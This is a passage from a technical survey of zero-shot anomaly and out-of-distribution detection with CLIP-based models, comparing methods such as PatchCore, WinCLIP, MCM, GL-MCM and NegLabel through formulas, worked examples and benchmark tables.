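These counts are small and depend on what researchers call their work. Miller and colleagues' 2024 study of deleted class names has "open-set recognition" in its title, yet it defines an unknown the same way CLIP-based OOD detection does. This supports the view that open-set recognition and OOD detection have merged, though the older name is still in use. Miyai and colleagues expect that harder, more fine-grained datasets could revive one-class novelty detection.

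### Learning what normal parts look like

Defects are rare and varied, so factories can seldom collect enough examples to train an ordinary classifier. Most anomaly detectors instead learn from images of good parts and flag whatever departs from them. PatchCore, a widely used method from 2022, does this by comparing small patches of images:

1. A pretrained network turns each patch of the normal images into a vector.
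2. The detector stores a sample of these vectors in a memory bank.
3. For a new image, it measures how far each patch lies from the nearest stored vector.
4. A patch far from every stored vector marks a likely defect, and the largest distances determine the score of the whole image.

The most common test of such methods is MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures, such as bottles, screws and leather. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists 3,629 defect-free images for training and validation and 1,725 test images. Detectors traditionally learn one category at a time. Jeong and colleagues report that PatchCore tells good parts from faulty ones with an AUROC of 99.6% when given all the normal images, and 83.4% when given one per category. Bottles are among the easiest categories. *MambaADv2* (2026) compares seven detectors that learned from normal images,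 six of which score 100% on bottles and the other 99.9%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues note that anomaly detectors can be used for OOD detection if all the listed classes are treated as one normal class. Conventional OOD detectors can't be used for anomaly detection in return, because they need class labels and each MVTec-AD category contains only one class.

### Describing damage in words

A detector like PatchCore needs new images for every new product. WinCLIP uses CLIP to avoid this. Its simplest version compares an image with two prompts, such as "normal bottle" and "anomalous bottle". If $s_n$ and $s_a$ are the image's similarities to the two prompts and $\tau$ is the temperature, the anomaly score is

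$$a(x) = \frac{e^{s_a/\tau}}{e^{s_n/\tau} + e^{s_a/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s_n - s_a)/\tau}}$$

The full method replaces each prompt with an average over many prompts, made by combining state words, such as "flawless" or "damaged", with sentences, such as "a photo of a [part] for visual inspection". Jeong and colleagues measured what each step adds on MVTec-AD. F1-max is the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at any threshold.

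| What the detector uses | AUROC | F1-max |
|---|---|---|
| a "normal" prompt alone | 34.2% | 83.5% |
| a "normal" and an "anomalous" prompt | 74.0% | 88.5% |
| … with many state words | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| … and many sentences | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| … and several crops of the image | 91.8% | 92.9% |

The "normal" prompt alone does worse than chance, so faulty parts tended to match it better than good ones did. Its F1-max still looks respectable because 1,258 of the 1,725 test images show defects, and flagging every image would give an F1 of about 84%. AUROC is therefore more informative here.

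WinCLIP locates a defect by sliding windows of 32 or 48 pixels on a side across the image and running each one through the image encoder separately. It also uses a score for the whole image. It compares each window with the normal and damaged prompts, then combines the scores of overlapping windows with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. If one window gives a pixel 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the result is 0.18 instead of 0.5. Encoding windows separately helps because CLIP was trained to match only whole images with text. When Jeong and colleagues compared the prompts with CLIP's patch vectors instead, the pixel-level AUROC was 22.4%, against 85.1% for WinCLIP.

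Words cannot specify every fault. One defect in MVTec-AD is an upside-down metal nut, which only someone who knows the correct way up can recognise. Jeong and colleagues therefore built a second version, WinCLIP+, which also compares the image with a few normal examples. Adding one normal example raised the AUROC from 91.8% to 93.1%.

They also used VisA, a harder dataset of 12 kinds of object, including four circuit boards. WinCLIP scored 78.1% there without examples and 83.8% with one. On one of the boards, PCB2, it scored 51.2%, barely above guessing, and adding descriptions of known defects raised this only to 56.5%. Such boards are still difficult. *Relation-Aware Evidence Routing and Confidence-Guided Adaptation for Zero-Shot Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 67.1% on PCB2, 98.6% on chewing gum, and an average of 84.7% over all 12 objects.

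Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *AnomalyCLIP*, replaced WinCLIP's handwritten prompts with two learned ones:

$$g_n = [V_1]\dots[V_{12}][\text{object}] \qquad g_a = [W_1]\dots[W_{12}][\text{damaged}][\text{object}]$$

Each $V$ and $W$ is a vector that replaces a word, and training adjusts these vectors while CLIP's weights stay fixed. The training images have whole-image labels and masks that mark the defective pixels. The prompts say "object" instead of "bottle" or "screw" because scratches look similar on many things, and Zhou and colleagues wanted the vectors to represent damage in general. Adding these prompts raised the AUROC from 66.3% to 90.8% on MVTec-AD and from 54.4% to 81.7% on VisA. The complete method, which also adjusts the text encoder's inputs, reached 91.5% and 82.1%. It also scored between 90% and 95% on three sets of brain scans, although its training images showed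 only factory defects.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In anomaly detection, a "zero-shot" method uses no images of the products it will inspect, but many such methods train on defects in other products. AnomalyCLIP was trained on the MVTec-AD test set before being tested on VisA, and on the VisA test set before being tested on MVTec-AD. This swap became standard practice, and OOD detection researchers also disagree about whether such training counts as "zero-shot". Training does not always help, since *Training Free Zero-Shot Visual Anomaly Localization via Diffusion Inversion* (2026) lists an untrained, prompt-based method called RAG at 92.5% on MVTec-AD and 86.8% on VisA, above AnomalyCLIP on both, though its code is not public.

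The best recent scores come from a method that uses no text prompts to detect defects. In *AnomalyVFM*, Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj (2026) trained a vision-only model on 10,000 artificial images. They had an image generator draw an object and then repaint part of it with a defect, such as a crack. A second network compared the two versions and discarded the pair if they were too similar, because the generator had probably failed to add a defect. Without this check, the average AUROC over nine industrial datasets fell by 3.8 points, from 94.1%.

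Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection*, also use no text prompts. Their method, CEAR, combines two image encoders, one of which was trained to recognise industrial products. CEAR outperforms the other methods in their comparison mainly at locating defects, but the comparison omits AnomalyVFM, which has higher image-level scores on both datasets. When one normal image of each product is available, *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) gets similar results to AnomalyVFM without training on defects.

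| Method | What it uses besides pretrained models | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP (2023) | handwritten prompts | 91.8% | 78.1% |
| AnomalyCLIP (2023) | labelled defects from the other dataset | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Bayes-PFL (2025), as reported by Fučka and colleagues | labelled defects from the other dataset | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| CEAR (2026) | labelled defects from the other dataset | 92.4% | 84.8% |
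| AnomalyVFM (2026) | artificial defects | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026) | one normal image per product | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| AnomalyVFM (2026) | artificial defects and one normal image per product | 97.2% | 93.8% |

Anomaly detectors can work without text because cracks and stains share features across products, and a vision model can learn these features from enough examples. Unlisted classes have no such common appearance, so an OOD detector needs information about the class list.

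### A scratched bottle and an unlisted dog

Suppose a factory lists "bottle", "cable" and "capsule", and an intact bottle has CLIP similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to these names. A scratch covers only a small part of the image, so a scratched bottle might have similarities of 0.29, 0.20 and 0.18. At a temperature of 1, as in Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), the top probability falls from 35.8% to 35.6%. A change of lighting or camera angle could easily have as large an effect. At a temperature of 0.01, both bottles score above 99.9%. The detector accepts the scratched bottle, which is correct when the task is to reject unlisted classes, but an inspection system needs to catch the scratch.

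A stricter threshold would reject many good bottles along with the damaged ones. Training CLIP to recognise the listed classes more reliably would not help either, since a good classifier should recognise a bottle whether or not it has a scratch. The detector lacks a description of damage to compare the image with, which WinCLIP's second prompt supplies.

If a dog appears in front of a WinCLIP detector for bottles, the detector may pass it as a good bottle. The dog resembles neither an intact bottle nor a damaged one, so its similarities might be 0.12 to the normal prompt and 0.11 to the damaged one. At a temperature of 0.01, its anomaly score is 27%. An intact bottle with similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 gets the same score, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two similarities. AnomalyCLIP's prompts give even less basis for rejecting the dog, since they mention only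 an "object" and a healthy dog is an undamaged object.

PatchCore should handle the dog better, because fur is unlike any patch of a normal bottle. The weakness is therefore limited to detectors that look for damage in general rather than model a particular product. It does not show up in standard scores, because MVTec-AD tests each product only on good and defective examples of that product. Miyai and colleagues observe that images of dogs are not expected in anomaly detection, and that this narrow range of anomalies makes handwritten prompts such as "damaged" acceptable there. In OOD detection, anything absent from the list may turn up, so a researcher who wrote prompts by hand for the unknown classes in a test set would be giving the detector part of the answer.

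The two tasks therefore need different baselines. For unlisted classes, a new CLIP-based detector should at least beat MCM, which uses only the class names. For product defects when no example images are available, the simplest baseline is a pair of "normal" and "anomalous" prompts, which scores 74.0% on MVTec-AD and 59.3% on VisA. WinCLIP is stronger and also needs no training. If normal images are available, the comparison should include PatchCore with the same number of images. A detector that must catch both stray objects and damaged goods on a production line needs to pass both kinds of test, because a high score on one is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

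## How much can a detector do with the class names alone?

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) needs only a list of class names and a frozen model. Given $K$ names, the model produces $K$ cosine similarities for each image, and the detector judges the image from these alone. Several other scores combine the same similarities differently, so they miss different unknown images.

In the table, $s_k$ is the image's similarity to name $k$, $\tau$ is the temperature and $p_k$ is the softmax probability. A higher score always means the image is more likely to be ID.

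| Score | Formula | What it measures at a temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | $\max_k p_k$ | how far the best match stands above the average match |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k s_k$ | how strong the best match is |
| Energy | $\tau \log \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$ | mostly how strong the average match is |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | how unevenly the matches are spread |

Suppose a user lists "dog", "cat" and "fox", and the detector receives a clear photo of a dog, a photo of a fluffy rug and a photo of a raccoon. The similarities below are invented but lie in CLIP's usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3.

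| Image | Similarities | MCM | Maximum logit | Energy | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.356 | 0.30 | 1.333 | −1.0975 |
| Rug (OOD) | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.356 | 0.20 | 1.233 | −1.0975 |
| Raccoon (OOD) | 0.30, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.336 | 0.30 | 1.392 | −1.0986 |

MCM and entropy can reject the raccoon but cannot tell the rug from the dog. Maximum logit can reject the rug but not the raccoon. Energy ranks the raccoon above the dog because the raccoon resembles all three listed animals.

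### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain such differences by level, which is the best similarity, $\max_k s_k$, and sharpness, which is the best similarity minus the average, $\max_k s_k - \bar{s}$. The dog and the rug differ in level but both have a sharpness of 0.067. The raccoon has the same level as the dog, and its sharpness is 0.007.

MCM cannot register level because the softmax does not change when every similarity rises or falls by the same amount $c$:

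$$\frac{e^{(s_k+c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{c/\tau}\,e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau}\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} = p_k$$

The rug's similarities are the dog's minus 0.10, so the two images get identical probabilities at any temperature.

What remains is sharpness. Write each similarity as the average plus a deviation, $s_k = \bar{s} + \delta_k$, so that the deviations add up to zero. When they are small compared with the temperature, $e^{\delta_k/\tau}$ is close to $1 + \delta_k/\tau$, and the sum in the denominator is close to $K$. This gives

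$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{K\tau}\left(\max_k s_k - \bar{s}\right)$$

For the dog, the approximation is 0.3556 and the exact value is 0.3559. On real data, De la Jara and colleagues found that replacing MCM with plain sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks.

A similar expansion of energy, at a temperature of 1, gives

$$\log \sum_k e^{s_k} \approx \log K + \bar{s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(s)$$

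For the dog, the three terms are 1.0986, 0.2333 and 0.0011. Only the last term depends on how the similarities differ from one another, and it is tiny. Energy therefore reflects the average similarity but almost none of the sharpness.

The best similarity equals the average similarity plus the sharpness, which is the gap between the two, so maximum logit is close to the sum of what energy and MCM measure. Level and sharpness are therefore not fully independent, since a high level can come from a high average or from high sharpness. An image that matches every class name fairly well can reach the same level as one that matches only a single name.

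Adding the same constant to every similarity changes neither entropy nor MCM. At a temperature of 1, entropy is approximately $\log K - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(s)$, so it depends on the variance of all the similarities rather than on the best one. With a thousand names, a best match that stands 0.1 above the rest adds only about 0.00001 to the variance, while a scatter of about 0.03 among the other 999 similarities would add about 0.0009. This fits the results of Ming and colleagues on ImageNet-1k, where entropy reached an AUROC of 62.3%, variance 73.0% and MCM 90.8%. Entropy and variance should rank images almost identically at a temperature of 1, so the gap between them suggests that entropy was computed at a different temperature.

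De la Jara and colleagues also tested whether level is what MCM lacks. They paired MCM with a second score and rejected an image if either score was unusually low compared with a sample of unlabelled ID images. MCM alone had an average FPR95 of 42.6% over five datasets. Adding level, measured on both the whole image and its patches, lowered this to 32.0%. Adding either entropy or variance instead raised it to 47.2%, so a second score helps only if it provides information that MCM lacks.

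Which quantity matters more depends on the class list. On ImageNet-1k, FPR95 was 61% for MCM, 75% for maximum logit and 97% for energy. On CUB-200, a set of 200 bird species, it was 23% for MCM and 2% for maximum logit. Most bird images match many of the bird names, so no single name scores far above the average, while images without birds match all the names weakly. De la Jara and colleagues found similar reversals across the seventeen datasets they tested.

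### MCM's results and its hard task

Ming and colleagues introduced MCM in 2022 as a distance-based method. Earlier detectors of this type represented each class by the average of its training images. MCM instead uses the text vector of "this is a photo of a [class]", so a new task needs no training images. MCM also needs no candidate names for the unknown classes, which two earlier CLIP detectors required from either a person or a caption generator.

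The main test of MCM used ImageNet's thousand classes as ID. The unknown images came from four collections: iNaturalist (here, plants), SUN and Places (mostly scenes), and Textures. MCM had an average FPR95 of 42.7% with CLIP-B/16, a base-sized model that splits images into 16×16-pixel patches, and 38.2% with the larger CLIP-L/14.

Training a classifier on CLIP-B/16's image features with ImageNet labels raised accuracy from 67.0% to 79.4%. But the classifier's largest softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 59.9%, much worse than MCM, which needs no training. The same classifier's energy score gave 35.9%, which is better than MCM.

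In the paper's best-known result, MCM scored 98.7% AUROC, 13.1 points above a purely visual baseline. The baseline, Mahalanobis distance, scored 85.6%. It averages the image vectors of each listed class and measures how far a new image's vector lies from the nearest average, allowing for the spread of the vectors. The known images came from ten ImageNet classes, such as Siamese cat, sports car and Swiss mountain dog. The unknown images came from twenty classes that lie near these in WordNet, such as timber wolf, zebra and moped.

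This gain is due more to the choice of baseline than to the value of text. On the same task, the trained classifier's softmax score, which also relies on visual features alone, reached 98.3%, 0.4 points below MCM. In another test, where the known images showed birds against land or water and the unknown ones showed similar backgrounds without birds, Mahalanobis distance scored 99.6% and MCM 98.4%. MCM's advantage over Mahalanobis distance was larger on the full ImageNet list, at 90.8% against 73.1%. MCM also needs neither labelled images nor estimates of how each class varies.

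### Why the temperature matters

MCM's default temperature is 1, but Ming and colleagues report similar results for any value from 0.5 to 100. The approximation above explains why. Once the temperature is large compared with the differences between similarities, raising it further rescales the scores but hardly changes their order.

At a temperature of 0.01, a class name that matches an image almost as well as the best match lowers the image's score, even when both names fit, as with "sofa" and "couch". At a temperature of 1, a synonym barely matters on a list as long as ImageNet's, because it is one of a thousand values in the average. If the average similarity is 0.20, adding a synonym with a similarity of 0.30 raises the average by only 0.0001.

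An extreme version of the low-temperature score uses only the difference between the best and second-best similarities. It had an FPR95 of 89.2% on ImageNet-1k, more than twice MCM's.

In *TAG*, Liu and Zach (2024) compared temperatures of 0.01 and 1 on ImageNet-1k with a different set of unknown images. For CLIP-B/16, FPR95 was 59.4% at 0.01 and 51.9% at 1. On CIFAR-100, the larger model's FPR95 changed little, from 78.0% at 0.01 to 79.4% at 1.

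Ming and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of the softmax. It assumes that an OOD image has no strong runner-up: its second-best similarity, $s_{(2)}$, exceeds the average of all the similarities except the best by less than some $\delta$. Let $\lambda$ be the threshold for MCM and $\lambda'$ the threshold for the plain maximum similarity. Then MCM accepts no more OOD images than the plain maximum does whenever the temperature exceeds

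$$T = \frac{\lambda (K-1)(\lambda' + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

For a list of 100 ImageNet classes, the reported estimates are $\lambda \approx 0.011$, $\lambda' \approx 0.26$, $\delta \approx 0.03$ and $s_{(2)} \approx 0.23$. These give $T \approx 0.65$, so a temperature of 1 satisfies the condition. However, this result is sensitive to rounding. A $\lambda$ of 0.0106 also rounds to 0.011, but it gives $T \approx 1.05$, and a temperature of 1 would then fail the condition.

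Liu and Zach object, more basically, that the theorem limits how many unknown images the detector accepts but not how many known images it rejects. As the temperature rises, every score approaches $1/K$. If the threshold stays fixed above that value, the detector eventually rejects every image, which satisfies the theorem but is useless. The case for MCM over maximum logit therefore depends on experiments, whose results differ between class lists.

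### What a longer list does to the scores

Adding a name can raise an image's best similarity but never lower it. If the user adds "doormat" to the three-name list, the rug's best similarity might rise from 0.20 to 0.28, and its sharpness would rise too, although the rug is still OOD. A longer list gives every unknown image more chances to match something, which makes the task harder for both MCM and maximum logit.

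The scores also shift with the number of class names, $K$. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own class and 0.20 to every other, its MCM score is 0.356 with three names, 0.109 with ten and 0.0011 with a thousand. With a thousand names the minimum is 0.001, so even a sharp match scores only slightly above it. Energy at a temperature of 1 rises by about $\log K$.

Ming and colleagues tested MCM and the plain maximum similarity, which is the same as maximum logit, on lists of different lengths. The table shows average FPR95 on the four collections described above.

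| Class list | Names | MCM | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 42.7% | 69.1% |
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Stanford-Cars (car models) | 196 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On the ImageNet lists, MCM's advantage grows from 2 points to 26. But list length alone doesn't explain the results, since both scores are almost perfect with 196 car models. Plants, scenes and textures are very unlike cars, so the unknown images match every name weakly. A long list of varied classes leaves far fewer images that match none of the names.

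To isolate the effect of length more carefully, De la Jara and colleagues drew eight random subsets of ImageNet's classes at each size and kept the unknown images fixed. Maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew. This is probably because some images match all text more strongly than others do, whatever they show. An image's average match over many names estimates this tendency, and MCM in effect subtracts it. With only a few names, the average is a poor estimate, and the best matches are easier to separate anyway.

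Part of MCM's success on ImageNet is therefore due to the length of the list of class names. The ranking on a thousand classes may not hold for a user with ten.

### Adding image patches

MCM compares the names with a single vector for the whole image. If a dog stands beside a bicycle and only "dog" is listed, that vector mixes the two objects, and the bicycle weakens the match. The image encoder cannot correct for this, because it weights the parts of the image without using the class list. Such images are common even in ImageNet, where most pictures of a stretcher also show people.

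Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score for parts of the image. CLIP normally combines its patch vectors into a weighted average and maps the result into the space it shares with text. They skip the averaging and map each patch vector separately. CLIP-B/16 then gives a grid of 14 × 14 patches, each with its own similarity $s_{i,k}$ to every name. The full score is

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} + \lambda \max_{i,k} \frac{e^{s_{i,k}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}$$

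The first term is MCM, and the second is the highest MCM score of any patch. Here $\lambda$ is a weight, not a threshold. GL-MCM adds information about where a match is sharp, but it still doesn't measure the absolute level of similarity because both terms use a softmax.

Besides ImageNet, they tested the score on two sets of everyday scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC. They divided each set's classes into known and unknown, then chose ID images that show one known class and at least one unknown class. The table gives average FPR95.

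| ID images | MCM | Patches alone | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% | 73.6% | 35.3% |
| COCO (60 known classes) | 74.0% | 65.3% | 62.2% |
| Pascal VOC (14 known classes) | 38.9% | 48.7% | 31.1% |

The combination beats both of its parts on all three averages. Patches alone do badly on ImageNet, where one object often fills the frame and a single patch may show only fur or metal. The patch term also takes its maximum over every pairing of a patch and a name, so an unknown image has 196,000 chances of an accidental match on ImageNet. With COCO as ID, GL-MCM was worse than MCM at rejecting textures (FPR95 of 72.1% against 65.1%).

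The weight $\lambda$ also affects what counts as a known image. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for the other two datasets, because a larger weight favours images in which a listed object takes up only a small part. A small weight suits a user who wants to accept only images dominated by a listed object, but the class names alone don't determine which weight to use.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

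Putting each class name into several prompts and averaging their text vectors can improve detection. Ming and colleagues used five prompts, including "a blurry photo of a [class]" and "a photo of the large [class]". This lowered the FPR95 of CLIP-L/14 on ImageNet-1k from 38.2% to 35.2%, slightly better than the result with the 80 prompts that CLIP's developers wrote. The averaging happens once in advance, so it adds no computation per image.

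Liu and Zach found that the prompts don't even have to be grammatical. For a picture of a china cabinet, CLIP gave the right name a probability of 79% with "a photo of a china cabinet" and 88% with "china cabinet of a a photo". Their method, TAG (text prompt augmentation), builds on this:

1. Shuffle the words of the prompt for each class, keeping the class name together.
2. Compute a detection score with the shuffled prompts.
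3. Repeat this, usually ten times, and average the scores.

TAG was applied to five scores. One is GEN, a generalised form of entropy that uses only the 100 largest probabilities. Two are softmax scores: MCM, which uses a temperature of 1, and another that uses 0.01. The table shows average FPR95 for CLIP-L/14 before and after shuffling. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k |
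|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax at 0.01 | 78.0% → 64.1% | 41.2% → 34.6% | 50.9% → 46.8% |
| Maximum logit | 63.1% → 62.3% | 50.1% → 39.9% | 63.9% → 58.3% |
| Energy | 73.8% → 67.8% | 57.6% → 49.6% | 75.6% → 73.1% |
| GEN | 76.2% → 70.5% | 39.8% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 45.8% |
| MCM | 79.4% → 68.3% | 39.3% → 36.1% | 46.9% → 50.0% |

Liu and Zach give an average of 70.9% for maximum logit on CIFAR-100 before shuffling, but their five separate results average 63.1%. The gain is 0.8 points rather than the 8.5 they report.

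TAG improves every score on the two shorter lists. On ImageNet-1k, it worsens the two best, and GEN without TAG has the lowest FPR95 in that column. So entropy-like scores can be competitive with MCM when their form and temperature suit the list.

Liu and Zach suspect that CLIP's text vectors for ImageNet's thousand names are too hard to separate. As evidence, they report that these vectors have a rank below about 710 in most models, so many are linear combinations of others, whereas the vectors for each of the two 100-name lists have rank 100. But CLIP-B/16's vectors have 512 coordinates and CLIP-L/14's have 768, so a thousand of them could not have rank 1,000 whatever the names were.

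More informative prompts can also make detection worse. With CLIP-B/16 and a softmax temperature of 0.01, FPR95 on ImageNet-1k rose from 59.4% to 68.2% when Liu and Zach added GPT-3's descriptions of each class. Adding random words or characters instead gave 66.1%, which TAG reduced to 58.3%. For MCM on a long list of class names, Ming and colleagues' five ordinary prompts are a better-supported choice than shuffling.

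### Reading earlier layers

The methods above use only the last layer of CLIP's image encoder or the patches from it. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) also computes MCM from earlier layers by passing their outputs through CLIP's final mapping. An earlier layer alone is usually worse than the last, but averaging the scores of several layers can help.

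The method needs some unlabelled ID images as well as the class names, because it uses the images to choose which layers to combine. For each possible combination, it computes the images' average scores, sorts these into a histogram and measures the histogram's entropy. It keeps the combination with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that tightly clustered ID scores are easier to separate from OOD scores.

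With CLIP-B/16, average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, lower than GL-MCM's 35.3%. Results varied widely by dataset, with FPR95 falling from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but rising from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN. Gains were less reliable for two newer models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to earlier layers whose predictions are nearly uniform or disagree with the last layer's.

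Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to medical images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy from histograms with several bin widths instead of one. On tissue images, adding layers kept improving detection with the medical model UniMedCLIP, but adding too many made detection worse with BioMedCLIP, another medical model.

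Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, question the use of entropy at all, having found only a weak relation between low entropy and good detection. Their method keeps the individual similarities instead of reducing each layer to one score:

1. Compute the similarity of every layer to every prompt for a set of unlabelled ID images.
2. Rank the layers by how much each adds to what the layers already chosen reveal about the image.
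3. Keep layers that contribute stable new information, judged by leaving out parts of the data.
4. Join their similarities to 32 numbers that summarise the visual features of the same layers.
5. Fit a single Gaussian distribution to the results and score a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre.

Because the similarities stay separate, the distance can respond to changes in their level as well as their sharpness. The table shows AUROC for two of the tests. MIDOG contains images of tumour tissue, and its near-OOD images differ from the known images in tissue type or in how laboratories acquired them. In the chest X-ray test, the known images are normal or show pneumonia, and the unknown images show other findings. This test uses eight prompts for the known classes.

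| Method | MIDOG, UniMedCLIP | MIDOG, BioMedCLIP | X-rays, UniMedCLIP | X-rays, BioMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 47.3% | 40.1% | 54.2% | 57.1% |
| Entropy-chosen layers, one bin width | 29.1% | 32.1% | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| Entropy-chosen layers, several bin widths | 54.6% | 36.4% | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, visual features only | 80.5% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| CLASP | 87.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 56.8% |

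CLASP's 40-point lead over MCM on MIDOG is not a fair measure of what earlier layers add. The test has only one known class, which Islam and colleagues describe with ten synonymous prompts, so MCM's softmax only compares synonyms. Mahalanobis distance is a better comparison because, like CLASP, it uses the 1,815 unlabelled ID images. CLASP scores 7 points higher than Mahalanobis distance with UniMedCLIP and 2 points lower with BioMedCLIP.

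The X-ray test is closer to rejecting unlisted classes, because the unknown images show different conditions. CLASP's best AUROC on this test is 66.4%, with two prompts instead of eight. With BioMedCLIP and eight prompts, CLASP does slightly worse than MCM, which needs no ID images.

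## What is gained by naming classes that are not on the list?

With only the names "dog", "cat" and "fox", MCM may fail to distinguish a rug from a dog. If the detector also has the name "carpet", the rug will match it better than any listed name, while a dog will not. "Carpet" is then a negative label, which the classifier never returns as an answer and uses only to draw unknown images away from the listed classes.

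In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) measured how much naming the unknown classes helps when someone already knows what those classes are. They gave CLIP the names of the known and unknown classes, applied a softmax over all the names, and used the total probability of the known names as the score.

| Known images | Unknown images | Negative labels | AUROC without → with them |
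|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the ten CIFAR-10 names | 69.5% → 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the hundred CIFAR-100 names | 89.2% → 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of house numbers | "number" | 93.1% → 99.7% |

The first two rows end at the same figure because the two tasks are equivalent once both sets of names are present: the probability of one set is one minus the probability of the other. When Fort and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye, they estimated their own AUROC at 96%.

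A real user doesn't know which unknown classes will turn up, so later methods try to get similar benefits from names they can find without that knowledge.

### Names generated from each image

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, introduced the term "zero-shot OOD detection" and a method called ZOC. They trained a caption generator on top of CLIP's image encoder, using captions from COCO. For each test image, ZOC uses the 35 most probable words at every position in the caption as negative labels. The OOD score is the total softmax probability of the negative labels.

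The generated words need not include the right name. In one example, the words generated for an image of a boat do not include "boat", but they still outweigh the listed classes. On five small benchmarks, ZOC had an average AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's maximum softmax probability.

But ZOC also generates words for ID images, and these often describe the listed class. For an image of an espresso, it generated "coffee", which drew probability away from "espresso" and made the image look unknown. This problem gets worse as the class list gets longer. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt ZOC for ImageNet with LLaVA, a generative VLM, as the captioner. LLaVA often wrote "dog" for images that ImageNet labels by breed, so they used ChatGPT to remove words too similar to the listed names. The average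 FPR95 was still 85.2%, about twice MCM's.

### Mining a dictionary

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, uses the same negative labels for every image and selects them before seeing any:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates.
2. Compute a text vector for each candidate and each listed name, using the prompt "The nice [name]."
3. For each candidate, compute its similarity to every listed name and find the value that only 5% of these similarities exceed. With a thousand listed names, this is roughly the 50th highest similarity.
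4. Keep the 10,000 candidates for which this value is lowest.
5. Divide them into 100 groups, compute a score with each group, and average the scores.

Within a group, let $s_k$ be the image's similarity to listed name $k$, and $n_j$ its similarity to negative label $j$. The score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

The score is the total weight of the listed names divided by the total weight of all names. Fort and colleagues' score has the same form but uses the true names as negative labels.

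Suppose an image of an otter has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog", its best listed match, and 0.28 to the negative label "seaweed", and all other names are too far away to matter. At a temperature of 0.01, the score is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30} + e^{28}} \approx 0.88$$

If the negative labels also include "otter", with a similarity of 0.33, the score becomes

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30} + e^{28} + e^{33}} \approx 0.05$$

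NegLabel needs its low temperature of 0.01, although MCM works better at a temperature of 1. MCM takes a maximum, which already picks out the best match, whereas NegLabel takes a sum. At a temperature of 1, a similarity of 0.33 contributes only 26% more to that sum than a similarity of 0.10, so thousands of poor matches outweigh one excellent match. At 0.01, it contributes about ten billion times more. When Jiang and colleagues gave CLIP the true names of the unknown classes in the ImageNet test, FPR95 was 64.2% at a temperature of 1 and 14.7% at 0.01.

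Summing over the listed names also solves the synonym problem, because weight split between "sofa" and "couch" is added back together. The same holds when CLIP splits the weight among different listed classes. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a husky in a shark costume, which CLIP labels "great white shark" but also scores as similar to two breeds of sled dog. All three names are on the list, so the total stays high.

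This probably explains why NegLabel performs much better than MCM on unusual-looking ID images. When the ID images were sketches of the ImageNet classes, NegLabel's average FPR95 was 27.4%, compared with 70.1% for MCM.

On the standard ImageNet test, with CLIP-B/16 throughout, Jiang and colleagues report the following FPR95 figures.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
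| ZOC | 87.3% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 85.2% |
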